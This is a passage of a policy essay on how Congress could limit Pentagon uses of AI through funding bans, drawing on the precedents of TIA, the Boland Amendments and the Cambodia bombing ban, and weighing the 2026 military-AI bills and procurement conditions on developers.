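The Pentagon delivered its report on time and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, so the automatic cutoff never took effect. But opposition grew, and that summer the Senate voted to end all funding, while the House wanted to keep the February limits. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, appeared to give the Senate what it wanted. It banned spending on TIA from "this or any other Act", and on "any successor program" at any federal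 agency. The negotiators also ordered Poindexter's office to close immediately and let only four of its less controversial projects continue at DARPA.

The same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. A classified annex described the tools, and the intelligence budget funded them. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens.

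Members of Congress disagreed about whether the deal had ended Poindexter's program. Wyden said "the lights have gone out" on it. Ted Stevens, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the deal moved the program out of DARPA without eliminating it, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed*.

Stevens was closer to the truth. In February 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of the projects, including some of the 18 data-mining projects in one of TIA's most contentious research programs, had moved to intelligence offices. Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million program at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office inside the NSA's headquarters. At least six of that program's contractors and university researchers had also worked for Poindexter. Steven Aftergood, who tracked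 intelligence agencies for the Federation of American Scientists, said the whole thing looked like "a shell game".

Two years later, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified two of the most important parts of TIA that had survived. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, for which the Pentagon had awarded a $19 million contract. ARDA had taken it over, and the contractor now called it Basketball. The other was Genoa II, which helped analysts anticipate attacks and had been renamed Topsail. A contractor's employee reminded colleagues that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". Basketball had funding until at least September 2004. Topsail received a $3.7 million contract in October 2005, but by early 2006 the Air Force was canceling it for lack of money.

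At a Senate hearing that February, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session, according to a transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*.

The evidence doesn't establish that the agencies defied Congress. The ban on successor programs was broad enough to cover Basketball, but the negotiators themselves wrote the exception that may well have allowed it. One would need to read the classified annex to know whether the transfers were legal.

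The ban had some effect. It closed the office, ended many of its projects and cost at least one contractor a seven-figure sum. It also made it illegal to use the surviving tools against Americans at home. It is much harder to tell whether agencies obeyed that rule. The NSA was secretly intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants during the same period, but National Journal found no document showing that it used TIA's tools to do so.

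The public also found it harder to follow the research. Under DARPA, Poindexter gave speeches about TIA and invited contractors to conferences. After the work moved into the intelligence budget, even its new names were secret. ARDA may also have scaled back or dropped the prototype's privacy-protection technology. The critics' success therefore put a legal limit on TIA's use but also made that limit harder to check.

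### The Boland Amendments

Poindexter had already played a part in the best-known evasion of a funding ban. In the 1980s the Reagan administration backed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress responded with a series of funding limits named after Representative Edward Boland.

The 1982 Boland Amendment barred the CIA and the Pentagon from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The administration said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and it kept supporting the Contras. For fiscal 1984, according to the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, Congress set a $24 million cap on any spending that would have the effect of supporting the fighting, whatever its purpose. In October 1984, after an uproar over the CIA's role in mining Nicaraguan harbors, Congress banned the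 support completely.

This last version applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities", according to Macmillan's *The Boland Amendments, 1982 and 1984*. The CIA ordered its staff to stop, but staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, kept the Contras supplied. They used money raised from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and profits diverted from secret arms sales to Iran. Officials later argued that the council wasn't an intelligence agency. A chart in the White House counsel's files, now at the Reagan Library, described one of the limits as a restriction on "funds" and not on conduct.

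The scheme became public in November 1986, and Poindexter, then the national security adviser, resigned. Courts convicted several officials of offenses such as withholding information from Congress, but none of breaking the funding ban itself. The ban had already ended in October 1986, when Congress approved $100 million for the Contras.

Each revision closed a gap in the wording, and the administration found another. Even so, the ban made supporting the Contras much harder. Officials had to rely on foreign donors and secret bank accounts, and the secrecy turned a foreign policy dispute into a scandal that badly damaged Reagan's presidency. An agency considering a forbidden use of AI might well decide that it wasn't worth the risk.

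### A ban that held

The US bombing of Cambodia ended in 1973 because Congress cut off the money. American troops had left Vietnam that March, but the Air Force was still bombing communist forces in Cambodia. In June Congress passed a spending bill that would have ended the bombing at once. President Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto.

Congress then attached the ban to other bills, including one the government needed to keep operating after the fiscal year ended on June 30. Nixon could not veto them all without shutting down much of the government, so he accepted a ban that began on August 15. The bombing stopped that day, but the compromise had let it continue for six more weeks.

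The wording left little room for argument. It covered both new money and money Congress had already appropriated, barred officials from financing combat "directly or indirectly" in, over or off the shores of four named countries, and allowed no waivers. Compliance was also easy to check, since reporters and Cambodians could see whether bombs were falling. Even so, the Pentagon had hidden an earlier bombing campaign in Cambodia from most of Congress by falsifying records in 1969 and 1970.

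The long bombing campaign never resumed after the ban, but later uses of force still occurred. In May 1975 President Ford, citing his constitutional powers, ordered strikes on Cambodia to recover a captured American merchant ship.

### Where a ban on AI spending could fail

A funding ban on an AI use would be harder to enforce than one on air strikes, because a forbidden search may cost almost nothing and leave no visible trace. Once the Pentagon has paid for a general model, an analyst can put it to a new use without a new contract or budget line. The search would still be illegal because public money pays the analyst's salary, but an auditor looking at payments would see only a software license. The ban would therefore need to require records of how people used the model.

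Secret budgets make the problem worse. As the TIA case shows, Congress can publicly ban a program while funding parts of it through a classified annex. Voters, developers and most outside experts can't tell whether a classified exception has undone the public rule. A few members of Congress do oversee intelligence spending, and there are good reasons to keep some of it secret.

Most limits in appropriations acts also last only a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defense spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), provides money for the year ending September 30, 2027. When Congress misses its deadline, it often extends the old terms for a few weeks or months, as it did with the first Boland Amendment. A temporary ban lets Congress correct a mistake or respond to better technology, but it also gives opponents a chance to remove the ban every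 year.

A president might refuse to obey a condition. The Justice Department accepts that Congress can deny money for a program Congress created, but argues that it can't use conditions to take over powers the Constitution gives the president. Stiff finds that the department's objections tend to concern foreign affairs, the armed forces, demands for information, and clauses that require a congressional committee's approval. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay without the 30 days' notice that a funding law required, because its lawyers said the president had the authority. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had violated the Antideficiency Act, but nothing was done to reverse the transfer.

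A ban on autonomous weapons could provoke a similar objection, because the president commands the military. But agencies sometimes comply even after a president objects. Stiff cites a GAO review of 19 provisions from fiscal 2006 that had drawn such objections. The review found that agencies had carried out 10 as written.

If an agency ignores a ban, it may be hard to find anyone who can sue. A plaintiff must usually show a concrete personal injury, and disagreeing with how the government spends money isn't enough. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications.

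Courts can enforce a funding limitation when it protects someone who is already a party to a case. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The department read this narrowly and kept prosecuting growers and sellers. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled that defendants could ask a court to block spending on their prosecutions if they had fully complied with state law. An American prosecuted with the help of a forbidden AI search might be able to make a similar argument, but only if prosecutors disclosed the search. Congress could help by giving affected people an explicit right to sue and requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI to defendants.

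### What Congress can't demand in return for money

The First Amendment limits conditions that control what a recipient of public money says. The leading case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. One condition barred them from using the money to promote prostitution. Another required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups objected that such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers, whose cooperation they needed.

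The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program. Nobody had challenged the ban on spending government money to promote prostitution. But the requirement governed what a group professed as its own belief, even when the group was spending private donations.

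Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the government may choose partners who share its aims, and that requiring them to say so is a reasonable way to find them. Roberts acknowledged that the line can be hard to draw, since Congress could try to define a program broadly enough to cover almost anything a recipient said. In 2020 the Court ruled that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment right to refuse the policy.

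The sample clause should be safe under this ruling, because it limits what the government does with a model and doesn't require the developer to say anything. A law that denied contracts to any developer that wouldn't publicly endorse "any lawful use" would be much more vulnerable, because it would require companies to profess a belief, which the Pentagon doesn't need them to do in order to use their products. The government could still argue that it was only choosing a reliable supplier.

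## What has Congress proposed, and what are the objections?

In 2026 members of Congress introduced at least six bills to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. Most would ban or regulate particular uses directly, without changing the Pentagon's funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee included AI rules in its June draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, and House and Senate negotiators published a compromise bill on December 8.

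### The case for a law

EFF welcomed Anthropic's refusal but was alarmed that a contract negotiation between a technology company and the government was deciding how much privacy Americans had. It trusts neither side to protect that privacy. EFF argues that a chief executive who does the right thing is "not a sustainable or reliable solution to build our rights on", because the next one may not do the same. It wants Congress and the courts to set the limits. Amodei seems to agree. Asked about the government buying data on Americans in bulk, he said, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

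A statute would also change what existing contracts permit. If Congress made a use unlawful, the "any lawful use" terms that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted would no longer allow it, even without renegotiation.

But such a law would have to reach beyond the Pentagon to cover EFF's examples of surveillance. Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a tool that maps millions of devices from purchased phone data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has proposed a central marketplace where intelligence agencies could buy commercial data. The main Senate bills of 2026 restrict only the Pentagon, so they would cover the NSA but not these three agencies. A broader bill, to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect, passed the House in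 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

### What the Senate bills would forbid

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on March 17, eight days after Anthropic sued the government. Democrats introduced three more bills in June. One came from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026) and another from Senator Adam Schiff, as Gizmodo reported. Coons and Reed introduced the third, which they summarize in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026).

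| Bill | Lethal force | Surveillance | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slotkin** | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defense secretary can waive this for up to a year at a time. | No AI monitoring of people in the United States without an individual legal basis, whatever the source of the data. There is no waiver. | The secretary must notify Congress within five days of granting a waiver. |
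| **Gillibrand** | No developing or using autonomous weapons, except semi-autonomous or non-lethal ones and supervised systems for local defense | No AI tracking of individual "U.S. persons" in the country, except for cybersecurity and protecting forces | Senior officials must approve high-consequence systems in writing. AI contractors must report stolen model weights within 72 hours. |
| **Schiff** | A human commander has the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. | A ban on AI in some kinds of mass surveillance | The Pentagon must keep detailed records of targeting decisions. Whistleblowers get protection. |
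| **Coons–Reed** | No lethal autonomous force without "appropriate human judgment". Operators must be able to shut systems down. | No warrantless AI monitoring of people believed to be in the United States | The Pentagon must test systems before using them and report to Congress every year through 2037. |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is weaker on weapons than her publicity suggests. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) says the bill would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". The bill's text instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each strike. But the bill ties other uses of AI in such weapons to the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen those rules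 by rewriting the directive.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to Anthropic's red line on weapons, but goes further. Its ban would remain however reliable models became, whereas Anthropic objected only because today's models are unreliable. The ban also covers developing such weapons as well as using them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), the bill also requires a designated person with authority to override the system in all "high-consequence decisions", including support for lethal targeting. The rule should therefore cover software like Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them.

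Slotkin's waiver is harder to get than most. The defense secretary must sign it personally and certify that extraordinary national security circumstances require it. The secretary must also certify that the system is no more likely than a trained human operator to do something its commander did not intend. This is a sensible test of reliability, but it ignores scale. If human operators err in 2 percent of comparable engagements, a weapon that errs as often would meet this test, but a human crew that handles 100 engagements would make about two errors, while a swarm that handles 10,000 would make about 200. The secretary can also renew a waiver as often as the test is met.

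Slotkin's wording on surveillance is unusually precise. The legal basis must be "individualized", so an analyst couldn't run a model over a whole city's phone locations to see who looked suspicious. The rule applies whatever the source of the data, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by buying records. But a legal basis is a weaker requirement than a warrant, and the bill lets officials decide whether they have met it. The bill contains no penalty for breaking the ban and gives nobody a right to sue. Gillibrand's ban covers only "U.S. persons", a term that generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Ohio would have less protection under her bill than under Slotkin's.

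All four bills would restrict the use of AI with nuclear weapons. The Slotkin and Coons–Reed bills would keep AI out of the launch, and Gillibrand's would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats, proposed a fifth bill. Kelly's amendment to the Senate's defense bill would turn Directive 3000.09 into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

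Republican support is clearest in the House. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July on a bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exception for missile defense. The "or" seems to let the Pentagon choose oversight over approval of each strike. A stricter provision would require commanders, for five years, to check every AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI.

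### Limits on money and protection for firms

Slotkin's bill forbids certain uses of AI without mentioning funds, and the sponsors of the other Senate bills also present them as rules on conduct. A ban on a use binds the Pentagon as firmly as a ban on funding it, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it, whereas most spending limits expire after a year. But a direct ban lacks the backing of the Antideficiency Act's penalties.

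In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed an amendment to the House's NDAA with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would impose a true funding limitation. Under it, "none of the funds" available to the Pentagon could be used to buy, develop or operate AI for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. One of the amendment's main tests is whether a police officer would need a warrant to do the same thing. That question is unsettled for location records that the government buys, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't cover them. Slotkin's bill would deal with purchased data better, though it does not limit funds.

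Congress could also protect the companies that refuse. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to do this, but a House committee rejected it 25 to 16. Such protection would make it safer for a developer to keep its red lines, even those stricter than the law, which the bills on military AI would not do. It would not stop the Pentagon from buying from a rival. A reasonable objection is that agencies drop suppliers for many ordinary reasons, and if every developer that lost a contract could allege retaliation, officials might hesitate to replace one that was performing badly. A narrower law could leave agencies free to choose their suppliers and forbid only further penalties, such as Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

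### The Senate committee's framework

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 to send the full Senate a defense bill containing a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Slotkin had told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected her proposal to be in the base text, the version from which the committee starts work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) finds that the framework largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and adds substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

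The framework would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Pentagon's directive already does, but it explains more fully what a weapon needs to meet that standard. A human operator must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. These records would help investigators when a strike goes wrong. They are also the framework's biggest improvement over a contract term, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

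The bill would also write the directive's existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. However, the Arms Control Association points out that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can order more tests in an authorization bill, but the office needs staff to carry them out, which depends on how much money Congress appropriates.

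A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Aviation has long used near-miss reports to find dangers before they cause a crash, and an AI weapon that almost attacks the wrong vehicle gives similar warning. The repository alone would not inform the public, since many of the reports would presumably be classified.

The framework would categorically ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association judges these surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

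The framework also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the legislation before Congress would prohibit military AI. The critic is right about the committee's bill, which would allow lethal autonomous weapons and is meant to make them controllable.

Who carries out the reviews may matter as much as what they cover. The Coons–Reed bill has the under secretary for research and engineering review a system before development and again before it enters service. Emil Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified its designation. An official whose job is to get new technology to the troops has little incentive to hold it back, though the bill adds a legal review by the department's general counsel.

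The framework's timing made it more important than its cautious wording suggests. On June 5, days before the committee voted, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision, if it became law, would effectively override that order by keeping humans in the process. The Senate committee wanted to write the rules itself, while the House wanted to tell the Pentagon what its rules should cover. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the House draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its own policy. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying which commanders authorize, supervise and end each use of force.

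### The compromise bill and the money

The House passed its version of the NDAA on July 22. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the compromise combined that bill with the text the committee had reported on June 16. The full Senate's version never became the basis for negotiations. In October, while the outcome was still open, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

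The negotiators' agreed text was released on December 8. As of December 9, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill authorizes $1.141 trillion and omits limits on the war with Iran. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the AI framework when it announced the deal. The June draft is a poor guide to what a final bill contains. Basumallik and colleagues note that a proposal to override state AI laws was removed from the previous year's NDAA shortly before it passed.

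The compromise also covers so many subjects that any one AI provision is likely to get little attention. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including an authorization for the State Department, a water projects law and a law on forests. Even Kelly voted against the Senate committee's bill, although it contained his AI provision. He objected to its cost and to the president's defiance of Congress over Iran, saying, "We cannot write them another blank check."

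The defense appropriations bill was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee had prepared a draft for markup, the session in which members debate and amend a bill, and dated it November 15, about six weeks after the fiscal year began. A limit like Foushee's would fit best in this bill, because the Antideficiency Act would clearly apply to the limit there. But the limit can't take effect unless Congress passes the bill. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which recommends $1.073 trillion, notes that in fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year under a temporary extension of earlier funding, for the first time in its history.

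### Is existing law enough?

The Pentagon's first objection to these bills is that they forbid things it already doesn't do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Slotkin responded to the same argument at a hearing, where she told defense officials, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", and blamed Congress rather than the Pentagon. Newswav reported both statements.

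Both are partly right. Rules do exist, but the law leaves a gap for purchased data, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. The June 5 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and then review it every year. Annual reviews may improve the directive as the technology improves, but they also mean that nobody outside the Pentagon can rely on it staying the same.

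If the Pentagon has no interest in these uses, a ban should interfere little with its work. Lawyers would still have to decide whether a search for foreign spies counts as profiling people in the United States, and cautious analysts might avoid legal searches. These problems are a better reason to draft the ban carefully than to reject it, especially when the government has treated a company's request for the same two limits as a danger to national security.

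### Military flexibility and China

A more serious worry is that a fixed rule will fail in a situation its drafters did not foresee. For example, a strict reading of the requirement that an operator be able to monitor and shut down any AI-enabled system could rule out the weapons that work best against jamming, because jamming a drone's radio link cuts off its operator. The Coons and Reed bill would relax its requirement for a manual override once AI systems are about as reliable as manned ones, but a war could begin before then.

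The bills mostly answer this with exceptions. Gillibrand's allows supervised systems that intercept incoming missiles, the House bill exempts missile defense, and Slotkin's includes a waiver. The Senate committee's draft did not address the waiver already in Directive 3000.09, which lets the Pentagon skip the usual reviews for an "urgent military need". Basumallik and colleagues think this left it unclear whether the waiver would survive, and suggest preserving some power to depart from the rules. Congress can monitor such a power through the previous year's NDAA, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and to state the reason and duration. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected end, since an emergency exception can otherwise become permanent unnoticed.

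Human approval also doesn't prevent every error. A strike on a school in Iran on the first day of the war killed more than 100 children. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that Maven picked out the school because its information dated from when the site was part of a military compound. A person who approved the strike using the same database would have made the same mistake. The House bill's requirement to check targets against a source that doesn't use AI might have helped, but only if that source was up to date.

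Another objection concerns competition with China, and Coons and Reed accept it almost entirely. They warn that China and Russia are adding AI to their armed forces at an accelerating pace and that failing to match them could give up a decisive military advantage. In a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Coons and Reed conclude instead that human oversight makes it possible to adopt AI with confidence.

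Their reply is strong on reliability, because commanders won't use a weapon they can't trust, and one that hits friendly forces helps the enemy. It is weaker for limits that would apply even to a system that performed perfectly. If China fielded weapons that needed no human supervision and they proved faster, Gillibrand's ban could put American forces at a disadvantage. The senators would then have to accept that disadvantage and defend the ban on moral grounds. The surveillance limits are easier to defend, because tracking Americans without a legal basis does little to win a war in the Pacific. Officials could object that Chinese spies operate inside the United States, but Slotkin's bill would still let them investigate anyone when they had an individual legal basis to do so.

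### Definitions that age and a Congress that delays

Laws change more slowly than AI. Slotkin's bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law, passed before ChatGPT existed, and relies on a directive from 2023. Definitions can also leave out the systems that matter most. The previous year's NDAA requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system, defined as one that is past the research stage and has at least 500 users a year, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful of users.

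They suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it. Foushee's amendment would have the defense secretary certify that its bans still fit the current risks and recommend changes. Either approach would help keep the rules current. But an expiry date lets opponents end a limit by doing nothing, and the secretary is not a neutral judge of bans on the Defense Department. It would be safer to let the technical standards expire and keep the basic prohibitions, such as the one on nuclear launch, which don't depend on how a particular model works.

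Congress's own record is the most awkward objection to having it, rather than companies, constrain AI developers. In 2024 it failed to close the loophole for purchased data. When it has legislated on military AI, it has often asked for plans and reports. Last year's NDAA required the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. By then, developers will have replaced most of the models now in use. The law also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to prepare for more advanced AI. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed, although the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

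A company can refuse a use within a day, while Congress may take years to act, so it makes sense to value a developer's red lines until Congress passes a law. But companies can excuse weak limits by saying that Congress should decide, and members of Congress can postpone a hard vote while a company takes the political risk for them. EFF complains that this is already happening, and that Americans have had to rely on a technology executive because their legislators did not act.

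## Would funding conditions reach how private developers build their models?

Most of the limits that Congress has considered for the Pentagon would not restrict how developers build their models. If Congress barred spending on AI that tracks Americans, the Pentagon would have to stop the tracking, but a developer could still skip a test for biological weapons or leave a model poorly protected against theft. To influence those choices through money, Congress would have to attach conditions to something the developer wants, such as a contract, a grant or a tax break.

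The federal government otherwise relies largely on cooperation. An executive order issued days before the June 2026 export control action lets some developers give agencies brief access to a model before release for security tests. BBB National Programs points out that the order depends on companies volunteering and does not create a comprehensive regulatory system.

### Conditions on companies that sell to the government

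Congress has begun using procurement conditions to influence how developers protect their models. Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI, covering dangers such as insider threats and poisoned training data, and to apply them to contractors that develop or host AI. This could help where voluntary promises have done worst, since Wang and colleagues found the least evidence that companies were securing their model weights. But the Pentagon must weigh the standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues suspect, based on Hegseth's January memo, that it will favor speed.

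A developer can comply with a rule about the models agencies buy by making a separate model for the government. Anthropic already had Claude Gov for national security customers, so such a rule might not change the version everyone else uses. To affect that version, the condition would have to apply to the company as a whole.

Federal purchasing rules have reached companies' private operations before. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 barred agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with companies that relied on such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar clause for AI could forbid agencies to buy from any developer that releases a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

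Congress would probably have to write such a clause itself. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated in 2021, several appeals courts blocked the order because they doubted that purchasing law gave him that power. Officials can also use procurement conditions to weaken safeguards, as Hegseth did when he asked for models with fewer constraints.

### When a developer would give up the money

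The Pentagon's 2025 contracts are too small to buy much influence over how the largest developers build their models. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table shows how long each company needs to earn $200 million, the most any of those contracts could pay.

| Company | Revenue | Time to earn $200 million |
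|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About 26 hours |
| **OpenAI** | More than $20 billion a year, at the rate it reported for the end of 2025 | Less than four days |
| **Google's parent, Alphabet** | More than $400 billion in 2025 | Less than five hours |

OpenAI's figure is about a year old, so the contract probably matters even less to it now. xAI had much lower revenue than the others when it won its contract, so the money would have mattered more to it.

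A company that cares only about profit will give up a contract when meeting its conditions costs more than the contract earns. Suppose a contract pays Anthropic $100 million a year but requires extra testing that delays its new models for every customer. Anthropic earns about $185 million a day. If it loses 5 percent of that to rivals for each day of delay, it loses about $9.2 million a day. Assuming similar profit margins on the contract and the lost sales, Anthropic would do better to give up the contract if the delays exceeded 11 days a year.

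How long a delay Anthropic could accept depends heavily on how quickly customers leave. If a delay cost only 1 percent of daily revenue, Anthropic could accept 54 days. If the condition covered all federal sales, and those were worth $1 billion a year, it could accept 108 days even at the higher cost.

Contracts are better suited to conditions that are cheap to meet. Publishing test results or letting an outside firm inspect security might cost a few million dollars, a small price for keeping a large customer. A long pause before releasing a dangerous model could cost billions, so a $200 million contract is very unlikely to persuade a developer to accept one.

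A shortage of cash could make a developer more willing to accept conditions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. But even if the whole $200 million were profit, it would have covered only about a third of that loss.

### Grants, computing power, tax breaks and electricity

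A large enough grant can influence what a company does outside the funded project. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, chipmakers that accepted federal money for factories in the United States had to agree not to substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years. Intel accepted these terms for an award of up to $7.9 billion.

Frontier developers do not depend on grants in the same way. Public computing programs, such as the National AI Research Resource pilot, mainly serve academic researchers and smaller organizations. Conditions on those programs could improve how startups and universities test their models, but they would do little to restrain a company like Anthropic, which Rijo reports has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power.

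Support for data centers is more promising because computing costs so much. A tax break or cheaper electricity that cut Anthropic's bill by 1 percent would save it almost $9 billion over the life of its computing commitments, about 45 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Many states already exempt data center equipment from sales tax, often in return for investment or jobs. They could also require an outside safety test for any frontier model that a company trains on that equipment.

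The company that receives the tax break often owns the building and rents out the computers, so it would have to pass the condition on to the developer. A state acting alone might lose the data center to a neighboring state with fewer conditions. States competing for investment therefore face much the same problem as the two developers competing for customers.

A federal condition would avoid that competition, but Congress would have to write it into law for it to last. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers, with security requirements for companies that used the land. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

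### Pressure through contractors and cloud companies

The government can put far more of a developer's revenue at risk by acting through its customers. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If $3 billion a year were at stake in the earlier example, Anthropic would do better to refuse only if the delay exceeded 324 days. But much of that pressure came from Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, an order the government conceded had no legal basis.

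Congress could apply the same kind of pressure more narrowly by letting contractors use AI in government work only if its developer met certain safety standards, while leaving them free to use any model in their other work. Developers would have a commercial reason to meet the standards even if they sold nothing directly to the government. However, officials might enforce the rule selectively against a company they disliked.

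Conditions could also apply to cloud companies, since developers need their computers to train and run models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to verify who their customers are, keep records and help enforce rules. The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI models while people are using them. It finds that 15 have technical foundations already in commercial use, but rates none as adequate against a highly capable government that runs the model itself. Cloud companies also can't control a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own hardware.

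Some cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud company that cut off the developer it had invested in would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its stake.

### Laws that bind developers directly

A law can apply to developers whether or not they want public money. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover the largest developers.

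| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. |
| **Main safety duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft |
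| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
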